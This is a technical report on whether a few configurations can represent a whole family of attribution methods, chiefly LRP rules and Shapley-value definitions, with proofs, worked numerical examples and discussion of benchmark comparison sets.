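# Whether a few comparison methods can represent a whole family of attribution rules

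## Attribution families and what a comparison set is asked to show

An attribution method scores how much each of a model's input features contributed to one output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores form a heatmap. For a model that predicts credit default, the features might be income, age and existing debt. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, and the methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

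Nobody can settle such a disagreement by checking against a true explanation, because, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out, that would require an expert who already understood how the network decides. Researchers who propose a new method therefore argue for it by running it alongside a few existing methods on the same models and reporting which one scores best.

Many existing attribution methods belong to families, whose members share a general formula or principle but differ in rules or settings. A configuration is one member with every rule and parameter fixed, and only a configuration can produce a heatmap. A row labelled "LRP" in a table of results therefore gives the result for one configuration, which may not hold for the rest of the family.

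### Gradient-based and Shapley-value methods

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. One of the first attribution methods simply uses that number as the score. Networks are highly nonlinear, so gradients can jump from one input to a near neighbour, and Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, describe several modifications. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which turns a sensitivity into an approximate share of the output. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the path from there to the actual input $x$:

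$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Expected Gradients repeats the calculation for many reference inputs and averages the results.

All of these methods except the plain gradient and Gradient × Input have settings to choose. Integrated Gradients requires a reference input and a number of steps. The comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* used five steps from each of five random points near the origin, or 25 evaluations per image. By the formula, a feature whose value equals its reference value gets a score of zero, so with a black reference image no black pixel can count as important.

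Shapley-value methods borrow a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players, with features in the place of players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over the groups that leave out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula averages the amount feature $i$ adds to the output across every order in which the features could join. This is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the full payoff, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

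Despite that uniqueness, the family has more than one member, because most models have no setting for "feature absent" and someone has to define $v(S)$. Sarpong and Commey list three usual definitions: fill in the absent features from one reference input, average over draws from a reference distribution, or average over the values that are plausible given the features present. The choice can change the scores. Suppose a model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and the two features are always equal and average zero in the data. For the input (1, 1), drawing the absent feature without regard to the present one gives scores of (1, 0). Averaging over plausible values gives (½, ½), because the second feature's value determines the first's. Both are exact Shapley values. Approximation adds more settings, such as the number of feature groups to evaluate in KernelSHAP, a sampling-based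 member of the family.

Much of the literature calls the reference input a "baseline" and uses the same word for the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, sort zero vectors, blurred copies, training-set averages and other stand-ins for missing features into a taxonomy of baselines. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that its methods do much better than "a random explanation baseline", which is a competing method. Haug and colleagues appear to use both senses in one sentence when they write that two of their baselines often struggled to outperform "the random baseline", which is not in their taxonomy and seems to mean a random ranking of the features. This report uses "reference input" for the stand-in and "comparison set" for the methods a study measures against, because a paper that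 "varied the baseline" may have replaced a black image with a blurred one without changing the competing methods.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a network. It starts with the output score, called relevance, distributes it over the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this step until it reaches the input features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a set of constraints, mainly that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP has been a family of methods from the start, since the paper states that different algorithms can satisfy these constraints and produce different results.

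A propagation rule is the formula by which a neuron passes its score back to the neurons that feed it. Write $a_j$ for the activation of a lower neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight that connects it to an upper neuron $k$, and $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for its contribution. Most of the common rules then fit one pattern:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

Choosing a rule means choosing the quantities $q_{jk}$, a point that *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) turns into a theorem. (Its word for these quantities is "reference", which has nothing to do with a reference input.) The rules that matter most are these:

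- LRP-0 sets $q_{jk} = z_{jk}$, so each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution.
- The epsilon rule keeps the numerator of LRP-0 and adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the denominator's own sign.
- The gamma rule sets $q_{jk} = a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})$, where $w^{+}$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. It favours positive contributions, more strongly as $\gamma$ grows.
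- The z-plus rule sets $q_{jk} = z_{jk}^{+}$ and drops negative contributions altogether.
- The alpha-beta rule normalizes positive and negative contributions separately and weights them:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^{-}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^{-}}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \beta \ge 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this last formula is the z-plus rule. The epsilon rule exists because LRP-0 can produce relevances of very large magnitude when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 4, 1 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 splits a relevance of 2 into 80, 20 and −98.

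The sign convention for the alpha-beta rule differs between papers. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, whereas later work such as *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses a minus sign and requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The configuration now known as "alpha 2, beta 1" is therefore $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the original notation. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) mixes the two conventions by printing the plus sign with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so the shares would sum to three if the formula were taken literally. The study's software presumably computed something sensible, but a reader who rebuilt the method from the formula would get a different member of the family.

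The rules give different results even for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron has no bias, a relevance of 2 to distribute, and three inputs with positive activations that contribute 4, 1 and −3. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ doubles the positive contributions to 8 and 2 and leaves the negative one at −3. These sum to 7, so the relevances of the inputs are 16/7, 4/7 and −6/7. The z-plus rule gives the first two inputs 8/5 and 2/5 and the third nothing. The alpha-2, beta-1 rule doubles the z-plus values to 16/5 and 4/5 and gives the third input −2.

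| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Inputs by size of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | −0.86 | 1, 3, 2 |
| z-plus | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 1, 3, 2 |

Every row sums to 2, up to rounding. In magnitude, the third input's attribution is three quarters of the first's under LRP-0, about three eighths under gamma, and zero under z-plus, where it drops from second place to last. The same drop happens within the gamma rule once $\gamma$ exceeds 2, so changing a parameter can affect the ranking as much as changing the rule. Conserving the sum therefore constrains the individual attributions very little. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately poor scheme that gives every input the sign of the prediction; on this neuron it would return 1, 0.25 and 0.75, which also sum to 2.

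Not every rule conserves relevance. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives 3.2, 0.8 and −2.4, a total of 1.6, because the stabilizer absorbs the other 0.4. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that most LRP rules, including gamma, preserve the sum, but that alpha-beta does so only when $\beta = \alpha - 1$. Even then, the neuron must have contributions of both signs for the sum to be preserved. If all three were positive, the $\beta$ term would vanish and alpha 2 would return a total of 4.

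Every rule in the table ranks the three inputs in the same order, from most positive to most negative. The order can differ between rules once scores from several neurons are added. If the same inputs also feed a second neuron, with contributions of 0, 1 and 4 and a relevance of 5, LRP-0 gives totals of 4, 2 and 1, while z-plus gives 1.6, 1.4 and 4. The third input therefore ranks last under LRP-0 and first under z-plus. A deep network performs sums like this at every layer.

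Practitioners seldom apply one rule throughout a network. A composite assigns different propagation rules to different layers, and Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) built the PyTorch library Zennit, described in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, largely around this idea. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes ready-made composites that include EpsilonPlus, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and EpsilonGammaBox. These three all use epsilon for dense layers. For convolutional layers, EpsilonPlus uses z-plus, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 uses alpha-beta, and EpsilonGammaBox uses gamma at 0.25. EpsilonGammaBox also has a special first-layer rule for inputs with known bounds, such as pixels. A network with 16 weighted layers and four candidate rules allows about 4.3 billion assignments, even with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ fixed. Composites reduce the number of choices by assigning rules according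 to a layer's type and position.

The way a programmer writes a network as layers also affects the scores. For example, a network with inputs of 2 and 1 might have two hidden units that hold their sum (3) and their difference (1), and an output that adds the hidden units. The output is 4, which is twice the first input because the second cancels out. Z-plus gives the inputs scores of 3 and 1 when applied to the two layers in turn, but 4 and 0 when the layers are merged into one. Canonization, which rewrites a network into an equivalent standard form before a rule is applied, is meant to remove such differences. It usually means merging batch normalization into the adjacent linear layer. A configuration has to specify this step too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) illustrates the range of options. It tried two main rules, each in all layers and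 both in combination, and considered three special rules for the input layer as well as merging the batch normalization layers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the selection of a rule for each layer as a design choice that authors should justify.

### What the metrics measure

Researchers score attributions with several kinds of metric. Faithfulness metrics measure how well an attribution reflects what the model uses. In pixel-flipping, for example, the evaluator removes features in order from highest attribution to lowest and records how quickly the model's output falls. Localization metrics measure how much of the attribution lands on a region known or assumed to matter, such as the object in a photograph. Robustness metrics measure how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity metrics measure how simple or concentrated the attribution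 is, on the view that people read sparse heatmaps more easily. Randomization metrics compare attributions before and after the evaluator scrambles the model's weights, since an attribution that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned.

A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared LRP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which covers patches of an image and measures how the output changes. The paper measured each heatmap's complexity by its compressed file size. On the image classifier VGG-16, the averages were 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients. In pixel-flipping, Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the decline then levelled off, while the other two methods removed evidence steadily until none was left.

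Each method was tested in one configuration, and some findings generalize to the rest of a family better than others. The article also reports that LRP produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16, against 5.8 for Integrated Gradients. Most of that gap comes from the procedures themselves. LRP needs a single backward pass under any of the usual rules, while this configuration of Integrated Gradients needed 25 evaluations, so one LRP rule can represent the family reasonably well on speed. It represents the family less well on file size, which depends on how many pixels carry small nonzero scores, because a rule that discards negative contributions will differ there from one that keeps them.

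### Four claims and what each requires

What a comparison set has to contain depends on the conclusion the authors want to draw from it.

The most modest conclusion is that a new method beats current practice. To support it, the comparison set must include the usual default, and a single configuration may be enough if the authors can show that people in the field use it. Identifying that default takes some care with LRP. Anders and colleagues call EpsilonGammaBox best practice but complain that software often provides LRP-epsilon or Gradient × Input as the only variant. The EEG study mentioned above used preset B of the iNNvestigate toolbox, which applies epsilon to dense layers and alpha 2, beta 1 to convolutions. Three groups of users could each have a different "standard LRP", and a new method might beat one of them and lose to the others. Defaults also change, so the conclusion can become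 outdated.

The claim that a new method beats LRP as a family is much stronger. It means that the new method outscores the family's best configuration, so the comparison set has to include that configuration or one close to it. Finding it takes a search on the model and metric in question, with a tuning budget (the number of configurations tried before reporting a score) comparable to the new method's. A small set can refute the claim if any member outscores the new method. If every member loses, the comparison shows only that the family's best score is at least as high as the best score in the set, and it could be much higher.

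Authors may instead mean that the new method beats a typical member, but "typical" requires a weighting of the members, and nobody supplies one. Suppose the new method scores 0.60 on a metric where higher is better, while configurations of one type score 0.50 and those of another score 0.70. If the weaker type makes up 80% of the possible configurations, the average over configurations is 0.54 and the new method beats it. If 80% of users work with the stronger type, the average over users is 0.66 and the new method falls short. Weighting all settings equally does not help either, because the parameter $\gamma$ can take any value from zero upwards, and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range. In practice, the authors' selection determines the weighting, so three epsilon variants and one composite make a "typical LRP" that leans heavily towards epsilon.

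The last kind of conclusion is about the whole family, such as "LRP conserves relevance" or "LRP ignores what the later layers have learned." One counterexample refutes such a claim, however small the comparison set. Establishing the claim takes a proof or, failing that, a comparison set that covers every distinct kind of member. Agreement among a few members can mislead, as it can for the neuron above. Someone who tried LRP-0, gamma and the alpha 2, beta 1 rule would see a negative score for the third input each time and might conclude that LRP marks evidence against a prediction, but the z-plus rule gives that input a score of zero.

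Which members count as distinct depends on the property under study. For negative evidence, the relevant difference is whether a rule keeps or drops negative contributions, and a study can cover both kinds with little extra work. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) covered both by running epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta on one fixed model. For conservation, what matters is whether a rule absorbs relevance, so a large $\varepsilon$ belongs in the set and a second value of $\gamma$ adds little. For transformers, rules also differ in how they treat attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes separate rules for the softmax and for the products of activations inside an attention layer, along with a variant, CP-LRP, that sends no relevance through the attention weights. A set with every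 rule in the table above but only one treatment of attention could not support a claim about how LRP handles attention.

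## What proofs show about members of a family

A proof can show that two members of a family give the same scores on every input, so a study needs only one of them. It can also show that two members must differ in some respect, even if their formulas look similar, so neither can represent the other. Both kinds of result exist for LRP and Shapley values.

### Rules that coincide

LRP-0 and Gradient × Input are the same method in networks that contain only linear layers (including convolutions), ReLU activations and max-pooling (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020, *When Explanations Lie*). ReLU activations replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling passes on the largest of several values.

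The proof works down from the output. Let $c_k$ be the derivative of the output with respect to neuron $k$'s activation $a_k$, and suppose that $R_k = a_k c_k$ for every neuron in some layer. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and the derivative is 1. Let $z_k$ be the neuron's weighted input including its bias, so that $a_k = \max(0, z_k)$. LRP-0 then gives the layer below

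$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,a_k c_k = a_j \sum_{k:\,z_k>0} w_{jk}\,c_k = a_j c_j$$

The middle step works because $a_k/z_k$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The remaining sum is the chain rule for $c_j$. At the input, the result is Gradient × Input. Max-pooling doesn't change this result, since relevance and gradient both go entirely to the largest value.

The equivalence fails if the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, because this multiplies every step by $z_k/(z_k - b_k)$. Sarpong and Commey list the epsilon-rule version of the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, where this problem cannot arise. The equivalence also fails for smooth activations. With GELU, which many transformers use, a neuron with a weighted input of 1 has $a_k/z_k = 0.84$ but a derivative of 1.08.

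Where the equivalence holds, anything known about gradients carries over to LRP-0. For example, a gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so LRP-0 gives the same scores for two networks that compute the same function. In the small network with inputs of 2 and 1, merging the layers changes the z-plus scores, but LRP-0 gives the inputs 4 and 0 both before and after the merge.

The gamma rule links LRP-0 to z-plus. At $\gamma = 0$ the extra weight on positive contributions disappears and LRP-0 remains, which is the epsilon rule without its stabilizer. For large $\gamma$, dividing the numerator and denominator by $\gamma$ shows where the rule is heading:

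$$\frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} \bigl(z_{j'k} + \gamma z_{j'k}^{+}\bigr)} = \frac{z_{jk}/\gamma + z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} \bigl(z_{j'k}/\gamma + z_{j'k}^{+}\bigr)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{z_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^{+}}$$

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, list this limit as a known result. It holds only if the neuron has at least one positive contribution. For the common version of the rule, which boosts positive weights rather than positive contributions, the limit also requires non-negative activations, because a negative activation turns a positive weight into a negative contribution. Residual networks can produce negative activations, so Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used a generalized gamma rule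 for these networks.

For the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 and a relevance of 2, the third input's score is −3 at $\gamma = 0$, −1.85 at 0.25, −0.86 at 1, −0.12 at 10 and −0.01 at 100. The score at the usual setting of 0.25 is therefore some distance from the scores at both ends of the family, LRP-0 and z-plus, so a study that tests only those two rules has not tested the usual setting.

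The z-plus rule is the same as alpha 1, beta 0, and it is also the rule behind Excitation Backprop, which other researchers proposed independently. On a plain ReLU network, a results table with four rows for LRP-0, Gradient × Input, alpha 1, beta 0 and Excitation Backprop therefore contains only two distinct methods.

### Why z-plus loses track of the class

Those two methods behave very differently in deep networks. Put the shares that one layer passes down into a matrix, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. Multiplying the matrix by the upper layer's relevances gives the lower layer's, so the attribution for a whole network is

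$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\,R^{(n)}$$

Under z-plus, the matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices tends, under some conditions, to a rank-one matrix as the chain grows longer. A rank-one matrix has the form $c\,d^{\top}$, where $c$ and $d$ are vectors, so multiplying it by any relevance vector $v$ gives $c\,(d^{\top}v)$, a multiple of $c$. The class to be explained enters only through $v$, so it can change the multiple but not the pattern. Heatmaps are usually normalized before display, so they look the same for every class, apart from a possible change of sign.

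The reason is easiest to see when each column sums to one, as under z-plus. Adding a layer at the top of the network multiplies the product on the right by another matrix, which makes each new column a weighted average of the old ones. An average lies between the values that go into it, so the columns move closer together. The proof shows that the largest angle between any two columns never grows and, outside a few special cases, must shrink to zero.

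Suppose, for example, that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Starting with all relevance on the "cat" output gives (0.8, 0.2) after one layer, and starting on the "dog" output gives (0.3, 0.7). Each further layer halves the gap between the two results. After ten layers they are (0.6004, 0.3996) and (0.5994, 0.4006), so nobody could tell from a heatmap which class it was meant to explain.

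The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit, that their size stays bounded, and that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when two upper neurons draw on entirely separate lower neurons. 1×1 convolutions violate this last assumption because each image position has its own inputs, so convergence takes place only within a position. Larger kernels overlap and mix positions, though more slowly than dense layers do.

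We can also conclude little about a 16-layer network from a limit theorem alone, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating the kernels as 1×1. The non-negative chains converged exponentially and reached a single direction, to within floating-point precision, after seven multiplications. They then tested trained networks by placing two random relevance vectors at a late layer, propagating both downwards and measuring the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image. Most of the backpropagation methods they tried reached a similarity of at least 0.99, and in a network with only six layers the median for z-plus was above 0.999999. In one VGG-16 example, the normalized z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" differed by a total of 0.000371.

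The theorem covers z-plus under all its names and two input-layer rules designed to give non-negative results. It does not cover alpha 2, beta 1, whose matrices contain negative entries, although that configuration converged in the experiments. Alpha 5, beta 4 converged considerably on ResNet-50 and less on VGG-16, where it also produced noisier heatmaps. The evidence of convergence for alpha-beta with a positive $\beta$ therefore comes from measurements on particular networks and may not extend to others.

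The theorem does not cover LRP-0, because LRP-0's matrices have entries of both signs, so a new column need not lie between the old ones as the proof requires. The columns could still converge to a single direction, as often happens when a mixed-sign matrix is multiplied by itself many times. The stronger evidence that they stay apart is that LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input in these networks and that its random vectors did not align in the tests.

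DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, was the other exception. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix at each linear layer. Positive relevance in the layer below comes from positive relevance through positive weights and from negative relevance through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the method split into two separate chains, both effectively non-negative, and converged as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the treatment of negative relevance causes the difference, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

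The problem is easy to miss because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, images in the standard datasets usually show one class of object. A heatmap that highlights the object therefore looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. They also allow that the problem may not affect some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local low-level features may predict the disease well enough, and the scans lack the conflicting evidence that a picture of a cat and a dog contains.

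### What the theorem leaves open for composites

Defenders of LRP can reply that hardly anyone applies z-plus to every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended a composite that uses LRP-0 or epsilon in the dense layers and z-plus or alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. They found that the composite's heatmaps change with the class.

The reply is sound as far as it goes. The dense layers no longer form a non-negative chain, so the relevance that reaches the top convolutional layer can differ between classes. Below that point the old argument applies again, but convolutions mix only nearby positions, so the chain collapses region by region. Roughly, the heatmap becomes

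$$R^{(0)} \approx \sum_g \lambda_g\,c_g$$

where $g$ runs over the positions in the last convolutional layer, $c_g$ is a nearly fixed pattern for the image area below position $g$, and only the number $\lambda_g$ depends on the class. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give the example of an 8 × 8 final layer, which leaves 64 adjustable numbers. The composite can make the cat's region brighter than the dog's, but it cannot show which details of the cat the later convolutional layers responded to.

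How much this helps depends on the architecture. VGG-16 has several dense layers, and its composite heatmaps changed when Sixt and colleagues randomized the weights, though mostly in the brightness of whole regions. ResNet-50 has a single dense layer after an averaging step that sends the same gradient vector to every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 kernels are enough to connect all positions, and the composite did not prevent the collapse. Passing a class-sensitivity test on VGG-16 therefore does not show that a composite would also pass on ResNet-50.

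These tests used composites with alpha 1 or alpha 2 in the convolutional layers. The theorem does not cover a composite with gamma at 0.25, because some of its shares are negative. Such a composite presumably behaves more like z-plus as $\gamma$ grows, but no proof establishes how quickly, and only experiments can determine this for a given network.

### Bounds on the size of the scores

More recent theory also separates the rules. Binder and colleagues asked how large LRP scores can become, because the answer determines how many attributions one has to average to get a stable result, for instance over recoloured copies of a medical image. They start with a total relevance of 1. For a network with $n$ layers, the range between the lowest and highest possible score is at most

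$$2^{\,n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} \quad\text{for } \beta > 0, \qquad 1 \quad\text{for } \beta = 0$$

Neither expression contains the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients grows with the size of the weights in every layer. According to the paper, the same is true of the bound for the epsilon rule, so alpha-beta and epsilon provably differ in this respect.

But the guarantee is much more useful for some settings than for others. With 16 layers, the range is 1 for z-plus and about 3.2 billion for alpha 2, beta 1. The inequality the paper uses implies that averaging 185 randomly altered copies is enough to bring a given pixel's z-plus score within 0.1 of its expected value with 95% probability. The same calculation for alpha 2, beta 1 gives roughly 10¹⁹ times as many copies. These are worst-case limits, so far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the guarantee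 is almost useless for alpha 2, beta 1.

If $\gamma$ is too small, negative contributions can bring the gamma rule's denominator close to zero. In their bound for the rule, Binder and colleagues therefore also assume that $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and that each neuron's negative contributions total less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times its positive ones. The bound does not cover the usual setting of $\gamma = 0.25$, which fails the first condition.

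Binder and colleagues also say that their bounds explain why randomizing a network's weights changes LRP heatmaps so little, and they present this as robustness to large weights. Sixt and colleagues consider the same insensitivity a failure. The two results are compatible, but only the rank-one theorem explains why the pattern of scores stays the same, because the bounds limit only the scores' size.

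### Equivalent networks with different attributions

Rao and colleagues show how much z-plus scores can depend on how a network is built. They start from a test that arranges four images in a grid, each with its own classification head. Each head is connected only to its own image, so the other three cannot influence its output and should receive no relevance. LRP passes this test almost perfectly in the original network.

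The researchers then insert a linear layer before the head. Most of its neurons copy the features that the head already used. Two extra neurons collect the features of the unconnected images, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and both feed the head with the same weight. Their contributions cancel, so the new network computes the same function as the original.

Suppose the connected image contributes 4 to the output and the other images' features sum to 6. With a connecting weight of 1, the head receives 4, 6 and −6, which still add up to 4. The z-plus rule discards the −6 and divides the relevance in proportion to 4 and 6, so the connected image gets 1.6 and the others get 2.4. With a weight of 100, the positive contributions are 4 and 600, so more than 99% of the relevance goes to images that cannot affect the output. LRP-0 keeps both signs, so the two extra neurons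 get relevances of 600 and −600, which cancel one layer further down, and the connected image keeps its 4.

| Network | z-plus: connected image | z-plus: other images | LRP-0: connected image | LRP-0: other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Extra layer, weight 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Extra layer, weight 100 | 0.03 | 3.97 | 4 | 0 |

The example rules out any general guarantee that z-plus gives no relevance to inputs the model cannot use. It also means that a good benchmark score for z-plus applies only to one way of writing the network. The example does not show that z-plus scores are this wrong in practice, and nobody would train a network with such a layer on purpose.

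### Deep Taylor Decomposition and the choice of rule

The usual candidate for a theory that could pick the right one among such different rules is Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2017 and later papers cite as LRP's theoretical foundation. DTD explains a neuron by comparing its actual input $x$ with a root point $\tilde{x}$, normally an input at which the neuron's output just reaches zero. Each feature's share is then $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$.

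A neuron with several inputs has infinitely many root points, and each gives its own split. Take the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 again, and let all three activations be 1, so that the contributions are also the weights:

| Root point | Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 1) | z-plus | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.69, 0.92, 1.23) | w² | 1.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

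The w² rule uses the nearest root point. The neuron's output is zero at each of the three points, and every row sums to 2, but the third input counts as evidence against the output in one row, as irrelevant in another, and as evidence for it in the last.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that when DTD repeats this step through a whole network, the result is the gradient times $(x - \tilde{x})$ if the root points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input. This is Gradient × Input when the root point is zero. If the root points vary with the layer's input, their rate of change enters the calculation for the layer below. DTD does not limit that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

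This result means that no one can defend z-plus, or any other rule, on the ground that DTD singles it out. The result is about the theory and does not make the individual rules arbitrary. Someone who chooses z-plus before seeing any heatmap gets one definite answer for each network and input.

The practical rules also break the theory's assumption that a root point lies in the same linear region as the input. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the network's gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf checked LRP-0, gamma at 1, w² and z-plus on a three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs. Every rule produced some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. The network was tiny and untrained, but it is a counterexample, and larger networks have many more linear regions.

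Only informal advice remains for choosing a rule. Montavon and colleagues first recommended rules by type of input, such as z-plus for non-negative values, but several rules can suit the same type. In 2019 they recommended a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma, and suggested asking users which explanation they find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose. They contrast this with Shapley values, which are given by the only formula that meets a set of four conditions.

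### One Shapley formula, several attributions

The Shapley formula is unique only for a given definition of $v(S)$, and several definitions are in use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness result therefore gives no reason to prefer one Shapley method over another. The four conditions concern $v$, but users want to know about the model $f$, and a property of $f$ need not carry over to $v$.

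Their example has a model that outputs $y^2$ and never uses its other feature, $x$. Nearly all the data consist of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), in equal numbers, and the input to explain is a very rare point, (5, 5). The model's output there is 25. The usual definitions of $v$ give these scores:

| Source of the absent features' values | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference input (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
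| Reference input (1, 2) | 0 | 21 |
| Random data points | 0 | 22.5 |
| Data points that match the present features | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the last row, $x$ gets half the credit because only one data point has $x = 5$, and $y$ is also 5 there, so learning $x$ is as informative as learning $y$. This does not violate the condition that a useless feature gets zero, because $x$ is not useless under $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a feature it never uses.

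The effect also appears in less extreme cases. Suppose the two features in the earlier model, which outputs its first feature and ignores its second, are no longer equal but normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that, for a linear model, filling in absent features without regard to the present ones gives each feature a score of $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For the input (1, 1), the scores are (1, 0) whatever the correlation. Averaging over plausible values instead gives $(1 - \rho/2,\ \rho/2)$, which is (0.6, 0.4) at a correlation of 0.8. The two methods agree when $\rho = 0$. Sarpong and Commey give the general condition that the features be independent, which real features seldom are.

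Even a fixed definition of $v$ can leave settings open. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. Matching on the training data gave nonzero scores to the seven unused ones. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, every feature identifies that patient uniquely and all ten scores are equal. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

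*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. Six of the methods, including KernelSHAP and its counterpart for decision trees, TreeSHAP, explain a single prediction and summarize influence with the Shapley value. They differ mainly in how they remove features, with options ranging from retraining a separate model for every group of features to drawing values from the data. Covert, Lundberg and Lee also built and tested more than 60 new methods by combining the three choices in new ways.

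The two papers disagree about which kind of removal is right. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over plausible values is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference input and give a uniqueness result for it, although the user still has to choose the reference. Much of the dispute is about what an attribution is for. In the example above, $x$ should score zero if the goal is to show which inputs the model's formula uses, but there is reason to give it credit if the goal is to show which features carry information about the output.

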